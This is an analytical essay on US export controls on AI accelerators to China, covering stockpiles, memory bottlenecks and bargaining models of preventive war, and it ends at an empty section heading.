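# Sudden or gradual chip denial: stockpiling and the pressure to act before a window closes

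## Chip denial, stockpiles and closing windows

Chip denial means limiting another state's AI capacity by withholding accelerators, their parts or the tools used to make them. An accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Few countries have the design skills, machinery and memory plants that accelerators require, so a coalition of those countries can in principle cut a rival off. The United States has led such an effort against China since October 2022. The effort has proceeded in steps, several of which left Chinese firms time to prepare.

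On 2 December 2024 the United States announced limits on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, set out the limits in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect that day, but sellers of HBM had 29 days, until 31 December, to comply. Chinese firms had started buying well before the announcement. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, pointed to earlier reports that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and wrote that many Chinese firms had spent the past year buying extra equipment in expectation of new limits. The announcement gap, the time from the first credible sign of a restriction to its enforcement, was therefore much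 longer than 29 days.

Such a gap can make a rival either safer or more dangerous to deal with. A government with a large stockpile of chips doesn't have to decide anything immediately, and it has time to build factories or bargain. But its planners can also estimate when the stockpile will run out. If they expect to be much weaker after that date, they have a reason to act before it. Which effect is stronger depends partly on politics and partly on the hardware, which determines what a state can store and for how long.

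### Parts, stocks and flows

An accelerator consists of a processor die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), several stacks of HBM and the packaging that joins them. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's dies. SMIC is basically the only firm in China potentially able to make dies for advanced AI chips, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging places the die and the memory side by side on a wired slice of silicon. Wang put TSMC's share of world capacity for the leading packaging process at about 90%.

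Outsiders tend to underrate memory. A processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Wang attributed half the cost of an Nvidia H100 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), against 40% for making and packaging the die. The dependence on memory is growing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic in Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of the memory beside the processor took more than three years to double.

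Different companies, often in different countries, make these parts, so a buyer can acquire and store them separately. Finished dies can be stored unpackaged, in a reserve called a die bank, and HBM stacks can be stored too. Packaging is a partial exception because it is a process and can't itself be stored, though a firm can stockpile the machines and materials for it.

The scarcest part sets the output. Suppose a firm holds $D$ dies and $M$ stacks of HBM, each accelerator needs $d$ dies and $m$ stacks, and the packaging lines can assemble at most $P$ accelerators in the period. The number it can finish is

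$$N = \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{M}{m},\ P\right).$$

In an invented example, a firm has stockpiled one million dies and two million memory stacks, and each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks. The dies are enough for 500,000 accelerators but the memory is enough for only 250,000, so half the dies are useless until more memory arrives. If the packaging lines handle 20,000 accelerators a month, packaging even those 250,000 will take more than a year. A coalition that wants to limit output can concentrate on the scarcest part. An observer who counts only dies will overestimate how many accelerators the stockpile can produce.

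All of this rests on the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is a quantity on hand at a given date, such as dies in storage. A flow is a quantity per month, such as deliveries from abroad or the output of a domestic plant. Export controls stop deliveries and leave in place whatever has already arrived. The time a stockpile buys, its runway, is the stock divided by the monthly shortfall:

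$$\text{runway} = \frac{S}{U - F},$$

where $S$ is the stock, $U$ is monthly use and $F$ is what the target can still make or buy each month. If domestic output grows during the runway, the shortfall shrinks and the stock lasts longer; if $F$ reaches $U$ in time, it never runs out.

Parts leave the stockpile when a factory builds them into accelerators, but the accelerators then work for years. A cutoff therefore stops computing capacity from growing before it reduces existing capacity. Wang observed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were still training models on Nvidia chips they had bought before the restrictions. At first, a state in that position falls behind only because its competitors keep adding capacity.

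### Four things to withhold

A coalition can deny finished chips, parts, manufacturing tools or remote access, and the delay before the loss is felt differs greatly among them.

A ban on finished chips stops new purchases at once, though the buyer can still use chips it has in storage. A ban on parts, such as memory or dies, affects the target's own chip designers, whose output falls only after they use up their reserves. Wang expected China's semiconductor industry to feel the December 2024 export controls only in late 2025 or 2026, because firms had stockpiled beforehand.

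Denying chipmaking tools takes even longer to have an effect. A factory that already has its machines keeps producing after sales of new ones stop. The damage comes later, when new plants open late or not at all and new product generations are delayed. SMIC, for example, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, but makes its better chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times. CSIS reported that many of the new tool limits aimed to make this method harder. Wang judged the Chinese memory maker CXMT to be six to eight years behind the leaders and thought that tool limits could lengthen the lag. Washington has restricted both chips and tools. Denying only chips would leave a rival free to buy the machines and make its own chips, and denying only tools would take years to produce results.

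Remote access means renting the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre, often in a third country, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Customers cannot stockpile rented computing time, so they lose access as soon as the provider stops serving them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented overseas computing could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. A country that rents chips because it cannot buy them is therefore exposed to a sudden cutoff, even if the controls on hardware were gradual.

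### US controls from October 2022 to the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarises its early chip controls in the preamble to its December 2024 rule. On 7 October 2022 it began to require licences for high-performance chips, computers that contain them and certain tools, and it extended the requirement to some foreign products made with US technology. In October 2023 it adjusted the performance limits for chips, added tools to the list and covered more countries to catch indirect shipments. That revision also barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then filled with American chips, and Chinese firms rented time on them.

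No country-wide limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) existed until December 2024, and CSIS wrote that Chinese firms could still acquire massive volumes of it. The new rule limits memory bandwidth per square millimetre. In practice, it permits HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict conditions and bars anything newer. The same package added 140 entities to the list of firms facing special restrictions.

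In April 2025 the US restricted another chip, this time with no grace period. Nvidia disclosed to investors that the government had told it to obtain a licence before selling China the H20, which the company had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. About three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences, which ended the restriction at least on paper.

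Export controls loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to US customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could cut the performance gap between controlled and freely sold chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

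US approval of chip sales to China did not quickly lead to deliveries. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that by May the Commerce Department had licensed 272,000 older-generation processors for four Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal". Sales picked up in the autumn, but on 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without publicly explaining why. China was partly responsible for the obstruction, because it restricts H200 imports to favour domestic processors. Financial Express reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

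Washington closed the rental route in the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The requirement can also apply to chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data-centre owners still have some notice. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New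 Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises them to check their current arrangements within a 90-day transition period, which ends in mid-February 2027 if counted from 19 November.

The rule also tightened the terms on which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026).

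Going into December 2026, a Chinese firm could lawfully buy an H200 with a US licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any, and large-scale rental abroad now required a licence too. The remote-access rule and pressure from Congress pointed towards tighter denial. But Trump suggested in a television interview, reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, in two or three years. Someone in Beijing looking back over these four years would not see a steady trend, which matters for any argument that assumes the target knows when its supply will end.

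### The pressure to act before it is too late

A closing window is a period in which a state believes it can still achieve an aim that will later be out of reach. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two kinds of window, a fading chance to attack and a growing vulnerability to attack. Both create a now-or-never incentive, the pressure to take a damaging or risky step at once because the state expects to be worse off if it waits. Jack Levy examined the military form of this incentive in "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War" (1987). Leaders who see their state losing ground to an adversary and fear what the adversary will do with its advantage may prefer a war now to a worse one later. Levy treated this as a motive that other considerations can outweigh.

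A state that expects to decline has an incentive to act early only if some step would help it more now than later. For a state short of chips, most of the possible steps are far less drastic than war.

The mildest response is hoarding, which gives the target more time before it runs short of chips. The target can also start a crash programme of domestic production to reduce the shortfall itself; Wang noted that Huawei and the Chinese government were already backing local HBM and packaging. It can retaliate economically to make the coalition give way while the coalition still needs something from it. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to widening chip controls, and later suspended the ban. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January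 2027, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Finally, the target can coerce third states, especially the coalition's weaker members. CSIS suggested that South Korea might rather let American rules bind its firms than adopt equivalent controls of its own, since relying on American rules would lessen the perceived risk of Chinese retaliation.

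Views differ on how the pace of denial affects these choices. Gradual denial may calm the target, because a stockpile and a growing domestic industry give it something to lose and make waiting tolerable. It may instead alarm the target, because each step confirms that worse is coming, while the stockpile provides both the means to act and a rough deadline for doing so. Some conclude that denial should be sudden, so that the target has no stockpile to fall back on and no period in which acting early would be an advantage. Others doubt that the pace matters much, since decisions about war depend far more on territory, military balance and domestic politics than on the timing of chip deliveries.

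## The case that gradual denial lowers the pressure to act

The argument that gradual denial calms a target draws on a theory of why states fight wars they could have avoided. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the split that fighting would probably produce. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states with sensible leaders sometimes fail to find such a deal. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't credibly promise to restrain itself later. If that is the main danger, the size and speed of the power shift matter a great deal, and a coalition can hope to control both.

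### Why a promise of restraint fails

Suppose a declining state and a rising state bargain over the same thing, such as territory, in every period. Next year the rising state will have better odds in a war, so it will demand more. Today it would gladly promise not to, because the alternative is a war now, at worse odds. But no court can enforce that promise, and the rising state will gain from breaking it once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and compares a war now, at good odds, with a long peace on bad terms.

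This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken. In the model, they agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims. Fearon also stressed that the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects to be invaded later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, and he saw the war as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining a grip on the oil market. Fearon's version fits chip denial better than the fear of a worse war later that Levy described. In chip denial, the target is the declining state and the coalition is the rising one, and the target can fear a future of one-sided negotiations without expecting anyone to attack it.

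In Fearon's model the declining state attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

Here $p_1$ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, $p_2$ is its chance from the next period onwards, and $c_B$ is the declining state's cost of fighting. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now; patient states have a $\delta$ close to 1. The left side measures how much the declining state's odds worsen. The right side is close to zero for patient states, because Fearon treats war as a one-time cost and weighs it against an endless stream of benefits, so a very patient state would fight over nearly any decline.

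Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a more general condition. (Its letters have nothing to do with the dies and memory stacks of the earlier formulas.) The two states divide a pie of size 1 in each period, so all the pies together are worth $B = 1/(1-\delta)$ today. Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by using force at time $t$. The most that the rising state can credibly offer is the whole pie now, plus whatever remains later once it has taken what it could then seize:

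$$1 + \delta\,[B - M_1(t+1)].$$

If $M_2(t)$ is larger than this, no offer will keep the peace. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. Suppose that war destroys a share $d$ of every future pie and that the rising state wins with probability $p_t$. Then $M_1(t) = p_t(1-d)/(1-\delta)$, and $M_2(t)$ is the same with $1-p_t$ in place of $p_t$. If $p_t$ rises once, by $\Delta$, and both states are very patient, the condition becomes $\Delta(1-d) > d$. A war that destroys a fifth of the pie therefore becomes attractive if the rising state's probability of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

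Force here can include actions other than war. Powell applies the same condition to coups, civil wars, and even laws that a government writes to constrain its successors. For a state short of chips, force could mean a blockade or a minerals embargo, provided that the step secures something lasting and taking it involves some loss.

### The same loss in one step or in four

In an invented example, let $\delta = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$. The endless series of pies is worth 10, and a war would reduce that to 8. The rising state's chance of winning will go from 30% to 70%. If the declining state fights today, it has a 70% chance of winning 8, which is worth 5.6.

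Suppose the whole shift arrives next period. If the declining state waits, it can get at most the entire pie today, worth 1. From tomorrow the rising state can secure 5.6 of the 10 by fighting, which leaves the declining state at most 4.4. Discounted by one period, that is worth 3.96, so waiting brings at most 4.96 in total. Fighting now brings more, so the declining state fights, even though the war destroys a fifth of everything.

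If the shift is instead spread over four steps of ten points each, the rising state can give the declining state the whole pie for four periods, which is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729$, or about 3.44. After that, the declining state gets the same 4.4 as before, but because it comes four periods later, it is worth only 2.89 today. The total is 6.33, more than the declining state would get from war. The rising state also prefers this deal, because waiting for 70% odds is worth more to it than fighting at any earlier point. The declining state ends up as weak as in the sudden case, but it receives enough during its decline to make peace worthwhile.

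| Periods over which the odds shift | Value of fighting now | Best credible deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 5.46 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 5.60 | 6.33 |

The result depends heavily on how patient leaders are. With $\delta = 0.99$, the pies are worth 100 and fighting now is worth 56, while the best four-step deal is worth about 46. The shift would have to take about 24 periods for peace to be worth more than fighting. A few good years matter little to leaders who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Krainin (2015) concluded more generally that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough. A phase-in of three or four years might therefore calm a government worried about its next few years but do little for one that plans decades ahead.

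Another of Fearon's models, which Powell discusses, comes closer to how export controls work. Each concession strengthens the stronger side further, so it soon demands another. Fearon proved that the weaker side still never fights, as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly. The stronger side keeps demanding just enough to leave its rival indifferent between yielding and fighting, so the rival never gets more than a war would have given it. A coalition that tightens chip controls a little at a time could do much the same to its target.

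### What a reserve lets leaders do

Gradual denial takes away one source of computing power at a time, and a stockpile covers part of each loss. That gives both governments time to change the outcome.

The two sides can bargain over supply itself. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may gain from limiting its own new strength or passing some of it to its rival, since this can remove the rival's reason to attack. European powers once did this with territory and called it "compensation". Chips suit this kind of bargain well because a government can license them by the thousand. The capped H200 sales that Washington approved took this form, whatever Washington's motive. A coalition that has cut off everything at once can also restore supply, but the target may have acted by then.

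The target can also look for substitutes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) gives several examples from China. After Washington barred Huawei from buying advanced chips, the company built its mobile base stations with older ones. Other firms link large numbers of weaker chips to train AI models. One expert quoted in the article thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. Using more chips is expensive and takes more electricity, but it's a much smaller loss than having no chips.

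Finally, time can let governments correct misreadings of each other's resolve. In July 1914 the German foreign minister wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russian warnings made little impression on Berlin. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a firmer warning until 29 July, when mobilisation and diplomacy had already made retreat difficult. Fearon explains that talking alone wouldn't have solved the problem because every government has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, so its statements aren't very credible unless they are costly to make. Chip controls are costly because each round deprives the coalition's firms of sales, and retaliation costs the target as well. A slow dispute lets both sides learn from such moves with less risk than if they mobilised armies, though Fearon warned that costly signals can themselves make war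 more likely.

### Waiting for controls to weaken

A target has another reason to be patient if it expects the controls to erode. The main historical evidence comes from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. Lind and Mastanduno found that the list of banned goods tended to grow while enforcement got worse. They think the two are connected, because when the list is longer, allies lose more sales, which they resent, and officials have more licences to check.

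Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s there were thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved their missile guidance. French firms sold restricted milling machines. When Toshiba, which had earlier refused to sell, learned of the French sales, it joined the Norwegian firm Kongsberg in selling equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Much of the other technology the Soviets acquired was stolen. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

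Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to weaken too. China matters far more to the coalition's economies than the Soviet Union did, no standing body coordinates the allies, and Chinese firms are much better than Soviet firms were at using foreign technology. Swings in American policy also suggest that controls will weaken. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software, then reversed itself within months, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, describe the policy as an oscillation that undermines the time advantage controls are meant to provide. Such reversals give Beijing some reason to hope that the next round of talks will reopen some supply.

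This is decent evidence for patience, but CoCom's exceptions didn't multiply until two decades after its founding, and the American lead took about ten years to halve. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within five years can't wait that long. According to the economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, CoCom probably also slowed the Soviets down. Controls that loosen can also tighten again, as happened with the November 2026 rule on rented computing, and a target that expects ever tighter rules has no reason to wait for relief.

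Waiting can also be expensive. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state could hold its position indefinitely but finds the cost unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. A state that must subsidise inferior chips year after year faces a milder version of this problem, and spreading the denial over more years doesn't remove it.

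Pham and Scholten argue that dependence on foreign suppliers helps restrain China from attacking Taiwan, because the island's chip factories would be useless without Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals. As China develops substitutes for these, it has less to lose from a war, so gradual denial could lower the risk of a crisis this year but raise it in ten years. Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would give China less reason to become self-sufficient.

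### When rules and power move at different speeds

The case so far depends on the assumption that gradual rules produce a gradual loss. But $p$ in the equations is the chance of winning a war, and the equations don't include the timetable of export rules.

With a stockpile, a state can lose chips at a different pace from the policy that denies them. Suppose a coalition cuts supply in four yearly steps and the target makes up each shortfall from its reserve. For four years the policy hardly affects it. If the reserve then runs out before domestic factories can take over, the number of chips available falls abruptly, and the gradual policy has produced a sudden loss. Conversely, a sudden ban on a state with full warehouses may take years to cause a shortage.

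To add a cliff to the numerical example, suppose a reserve holds the rising state's odds at 30% for five periods, after which they jump to 70%. The declining state has no reason to fight at the start, because its odds will be just as good next period and peace is valuable in the meantime. In the last period before the jump, it faces the original choice between 5.6 and 4.96, and it attacks. Krainin likewise found that a power shift may cause war only after a delay.

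A state's power probably doesn't closely follow its chip deliveries, because existing accelerators and trained models remain usable. A sudden cut in supply may therefore reduce what the state can do only gradually. But a breakthrough in AI could still shift power suddenly. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fearon's result that small demands never cause a war fails if the odds of winning can jump at some point. Powell calculated that, where war destroys a share $d$ of all future benefits, the jump must be at least $d/(1-d)$ to make fighting certain. That is 25 percentage points in the example, and even a carefully phased schedule of denial would fail if a breakthrough caused a jump that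 large.

So the effect depends on how the target uses the time. If it uses the reserve to negotiate some continued supply, or to build factories that are running before it runs out, the eventual fall in supply is smaller and the reason to attack may disappear. Otherwise, the target has only postponed the decision about whether to attack.

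## The case that gradual denial raises the pressure to act

The opposing view is that a stockpile makes early confrontation more attractive. Gradual denial gives the target time to build a reserve, and four mechanisms could then push its leaders to act: they can calculate when the reserve will run out, each new restriction leads them to expect another, they can survive a break in supply now but not later, and their stored chips lose value as newer ones appear. Each mechanism depends on different conditions, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

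### A deadline that planners can calculate

In a hypothetical example, a target has 600,000 accelerators in storage, puts 50,000 a month into use and can make or buy 20,000 a month. The shortfall is 30,000 a month, so the reserve will last 20 months. If the coalition tightens its controls and cuts the target's supply to 10,000 a month, the reserve will last only 15. Officials who had a general worry about decline now have a specific date to plan around. If a blockade takes six months to prepare, leaders have nine months to decide whether to launch one.

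Gradual denial gives the target a period in which it is still well supplied and knows roughly when that will end. A sudden cutoff gives it less opportunity to plan. If the target has little in storage, most of the loss is already unavoidable when its leaders first discuss it.

This mechanism only works if the government knows the figures. Companies such as Huawei and Baidu hoarded the chips and may not tell officials exactly how many they hold. Future domestic output is even harder to estimate. If planners in the example think supply could be between 20,000 and 35,000 chips a month, the reserve could last from 20 to 40 months. That range is a poor basis for ordering a blockade, though nervous planners might assume the shorter figure. Supply must also fall steeply, because a slow decline doesn't give planners a particular month to act. The best supporting evidence would be planning documents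 that tie a military or diplomatic decision to the state of the reserve. If officials respond to a shrinking reserve only by rationing chips and building factories, the mechanism is probably weak.

### Expecting the next restriction

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders respond to the trade they expect, which can differ greatly from their current trade. Liberal theorists hold that trade prevents war because war would destroy that trade. Realists reply that dependence on a rival makes a state vulnerable and may lead it to fight. Copeland thinks either can be right, because a dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue but may consider war if it expects to lose it.

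McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, published three reviews of the book with a reply from Copeland. Much of the discussion concerns a simple example. A state that doesn't trade has an output of 100. Trade lets it specialise, which raises output to 110. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the state has built its economy around imports that no longer arrive. Copeland therefore puts its dependence at 25, the whole gap between 110 and 85. If leaders think that trade will continue with probability $q$, these figures imply an expected output of

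$$110q + 85(1-q) = 85 + 25q.$$

At $q = 0.9$ the state expects output of 107.5. At $q = 0.4$ it expects 95, less than if it had never traded. Its actual output is 110 in both cases, so an observer with only the trade statistics would miss the change.

Each step of gradual denial can lower $q$, even if it does little damage. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that Washington wants to cut off everything. It assumes that a government with that aim would tighten controls in 90% of years, and one with limited aims in 50%. After four consecutive years of tightening, Bayes' rule raises the 20% to about 72%. One year without new restrictions would then lower it to about 34%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the real record is hard to interpret. Washington tightened controls repeatedly from 2022 but approved H200 sales in December 2025.

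The apparent purpose of the rules also affects expectations. The Stockholm think tank ISDP (2023) describes the October 2022 controls as a turn towards broad suppression of China's technology, when Washington could have used the threat of future restrictions as leverage. A threatened country can keep its supply by doing what the other side wants, an option that suppression removes. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* similarly says that Beijing assumes the controls are meant to hamper its technological progress.

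Copeland argues that even pessimistic great powers usually try diplomacy before war, because they fear a "trade-security spiral", in which each side's attempts to reduce its dependence alarm the other. According to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, a review of his later book, he expects leaders to take a harder line when the danger of long-term decline outweighs the danger of such a spiral. So before the target takes a harder line, it must expect more restrictions and think they will seriously weaken it.

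The historical support is weaker than it first looks. Copeland covers 40 episodes of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991 and finds support for his theory in 86.7% of them. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, objected that the sample contains only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often states expected to lose trade but stayed peaceful. During the 45 years that CoCom restricted Soviet access to technology, the superpowers went through many crises but never fought each other directly.

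China's behaviour is ambiguous too. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a dual approach in which the government invests in domestic chips while companies seek American ones for the near term. Beijing has restricted H200 imports, though a government that feared an imminent cutoff would presumably buy as many as it could. The restrictions suggest confidence in domestic production, but they also fit Copeland's theory, which predicts that a pessimistic state will try to become less dependent.

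### Affording a confrontation only while the reserve lasts

Dependence on imported chips can deter a state from starting a conflict that would interrupt the supply. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considered whether the United States and its partners should restrict more chip technology to prolong China's reliance on imports. A stockpile weakens this deterrent until the stored chips run out.

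In the earlier example, suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 chips the target gets each month come from abroad and that a confrontation would stop them. The shortfall would rise to 35,000 a month. A reserve of 600,000 would cover 17 months of confrontation. After a year of normal use the reserve would be down to 240,000, enough for about seven months. If planners expect a confrontation to last a year, they need 420,000 chips when it starts, and the reserve will fall to that level after six months. Their deadline therefore comes 14 months before the reserve runs out.

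Gradual denial raises the pressure to act only if new chips matter during the confrontation itself. Installed accelerators keep working, so a war of a few weeks would probably end before missed deliveries made a difference. The argument applies better to a long blockade or a trade dispute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, note that China has used its control of rare-earth exports more aggressively but may have less economic leverage in future. A government with stockpiled chips and temporary leverage over minerals has two reasons to retaliate soon.

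War would bring far larger losses than a chip shortage. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe war with the United States would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35%. He argues that if the loss of chips could deter Beijing, it would probably wait until it no longer needed foreign ones, and that if it were willing to accept the costs of war, losing chips wouldn't stop it. A stockpile complicates the first half of this argument because it makes China self-sufficient for a while. But Beijing would still prefer to wait if it expected domestic factories to make that self-sufficiency permanent, so gradual denial raises the pressure to act only if Beijing is also pessimistic about domestic output.

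A target with nothing left to protect can also become less cautious. Hsu (2022) warned in Project Syndicate that cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading" Taiwan. Complete denial removes a reason for restraint, because a target that still has some imports would lose them in a confrontation.

### Chips that age in storage

A stored chip works as well as it did when new, but its rivals improve. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a doubling of arithmetic speed every 1.43 years, a chip that was the best available three years ago has

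$$2^{-3/1.43} \approx 0.23$$

of the speed of a new one. For arithmetic, a reserve of 600,000 such chips is then worth about 140,000 of the newest. It holds its value better for work that depends on memory, which has improved more slowly: the old chip still has over half the bandwidth of a new one. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect China's hardware disadvantage to grow as more powerful American chips appear, unless Washington relaxes its controls. If a state plans to use its reserve in a contest with the coalition, each year of waiting makes the reserve less useful.

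This argument applies only where relative performance matters. A government that wants to train models as good as the coalition's loses a great deal when someone else buys a faster chip, but one that wants to run an existing model for logistics or surveillance loses nothing.

Even then, ageing is mainly a reason to use the chips, which the target can do without confronting anyone. It can install them in data centres and train models on them while the chips are still fairly competitive. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of computing power, and that the head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China's computing power was limited. Companies that short of capacity are unlikely to leave many finished accelerators in storage, though dies and memory stacks may wait longer for missing parts or packaging. If the target rushes its reserve into use,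 ageing creates little pressure for confrontation, but the target has fewer chips in reserve for a later break in supply.

### Taiwan and the closing window

Published arguments that chip controls encourage early action mostly concern Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Analysts have long called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China would lose valuable supplies if it attacked. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls have weakened the shield. China can no longer freely buy TSMC's best chips, while American AI companies still depend on them, so halting production might hurt the United States more than China.

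Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe American dependence on Taiwan's chips as a "shrinking window of opportunity" for Beijing. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but they think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Until then, an attack could slow American AI development and give China a chance to catch up. Afterwards it would achieve much less. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still think politics will be the most important factor. They say Chinese leaders may not believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, is imminent, and they point to China's fragile economy and questions about its army's readiness. Defense One (2025) similarly argues that if Beijing expects AGI within four years, its growing pressure on Taiwan looks more menacing.

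In *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, Moore lists 13 factors that Xi might weigh and concludes that 11 of them favour acting sooner. Two of the 11 concern chips. The first is that TSMC's factories in Taiwan are at the height of their strategic value, which Moore expects to fall within two or three years as overseas plants open. The second is that export restrictions will keep eroding Chinese industry. The count of 11 is less precise than it seems, because several factors overlap. Two concern hypersonic weapons, for example, and two concern hostility between Washington and Beijing. Moore also counts every factor equally, although China's military readiness, which favours waiting, could easily matter more than several others combined.

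In a paper published by the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion also warns of a "closing window", but he means one created by an American military build-up. On chips he argues the reverse. Like Pham and Scholten, he thinks captured TSMC factories couldn't keep running without foreign machines and materials. He adds that they would soon fall behind their competitors.

That is a strong objection to the idea that China would invade to obtain chips, and Moore himself doubts that TSMC's engineers would cooperate with an occupation. It is a much weaker objection to the argument in Lawfare, because China wouldn't need working factories to deny their output to the United States. The remaining disagreement is about how much China would lose by stopping production. McCallion points out that the United States and China are the world's two largest chip markets and that both would suffer badly.

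None of these works compares slow denial with fast denial. The window that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe depends on American reliance on Taiwan and would exist even if Washington had imposed every control on the same day. Moore comes closest when he describes restrictions wearing down Chinese industry over time, but a sudden cutoff could do the same damage sooner. These works therefore support the claim that gradual denial is more dangerous only indirectly. They give reasons to think that denial can make early action attractive, but they don't establish that imposing it in steps makes early action more attractive. Hsu does address complete denial, and he warns about going too far.

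### A distant loss may never come

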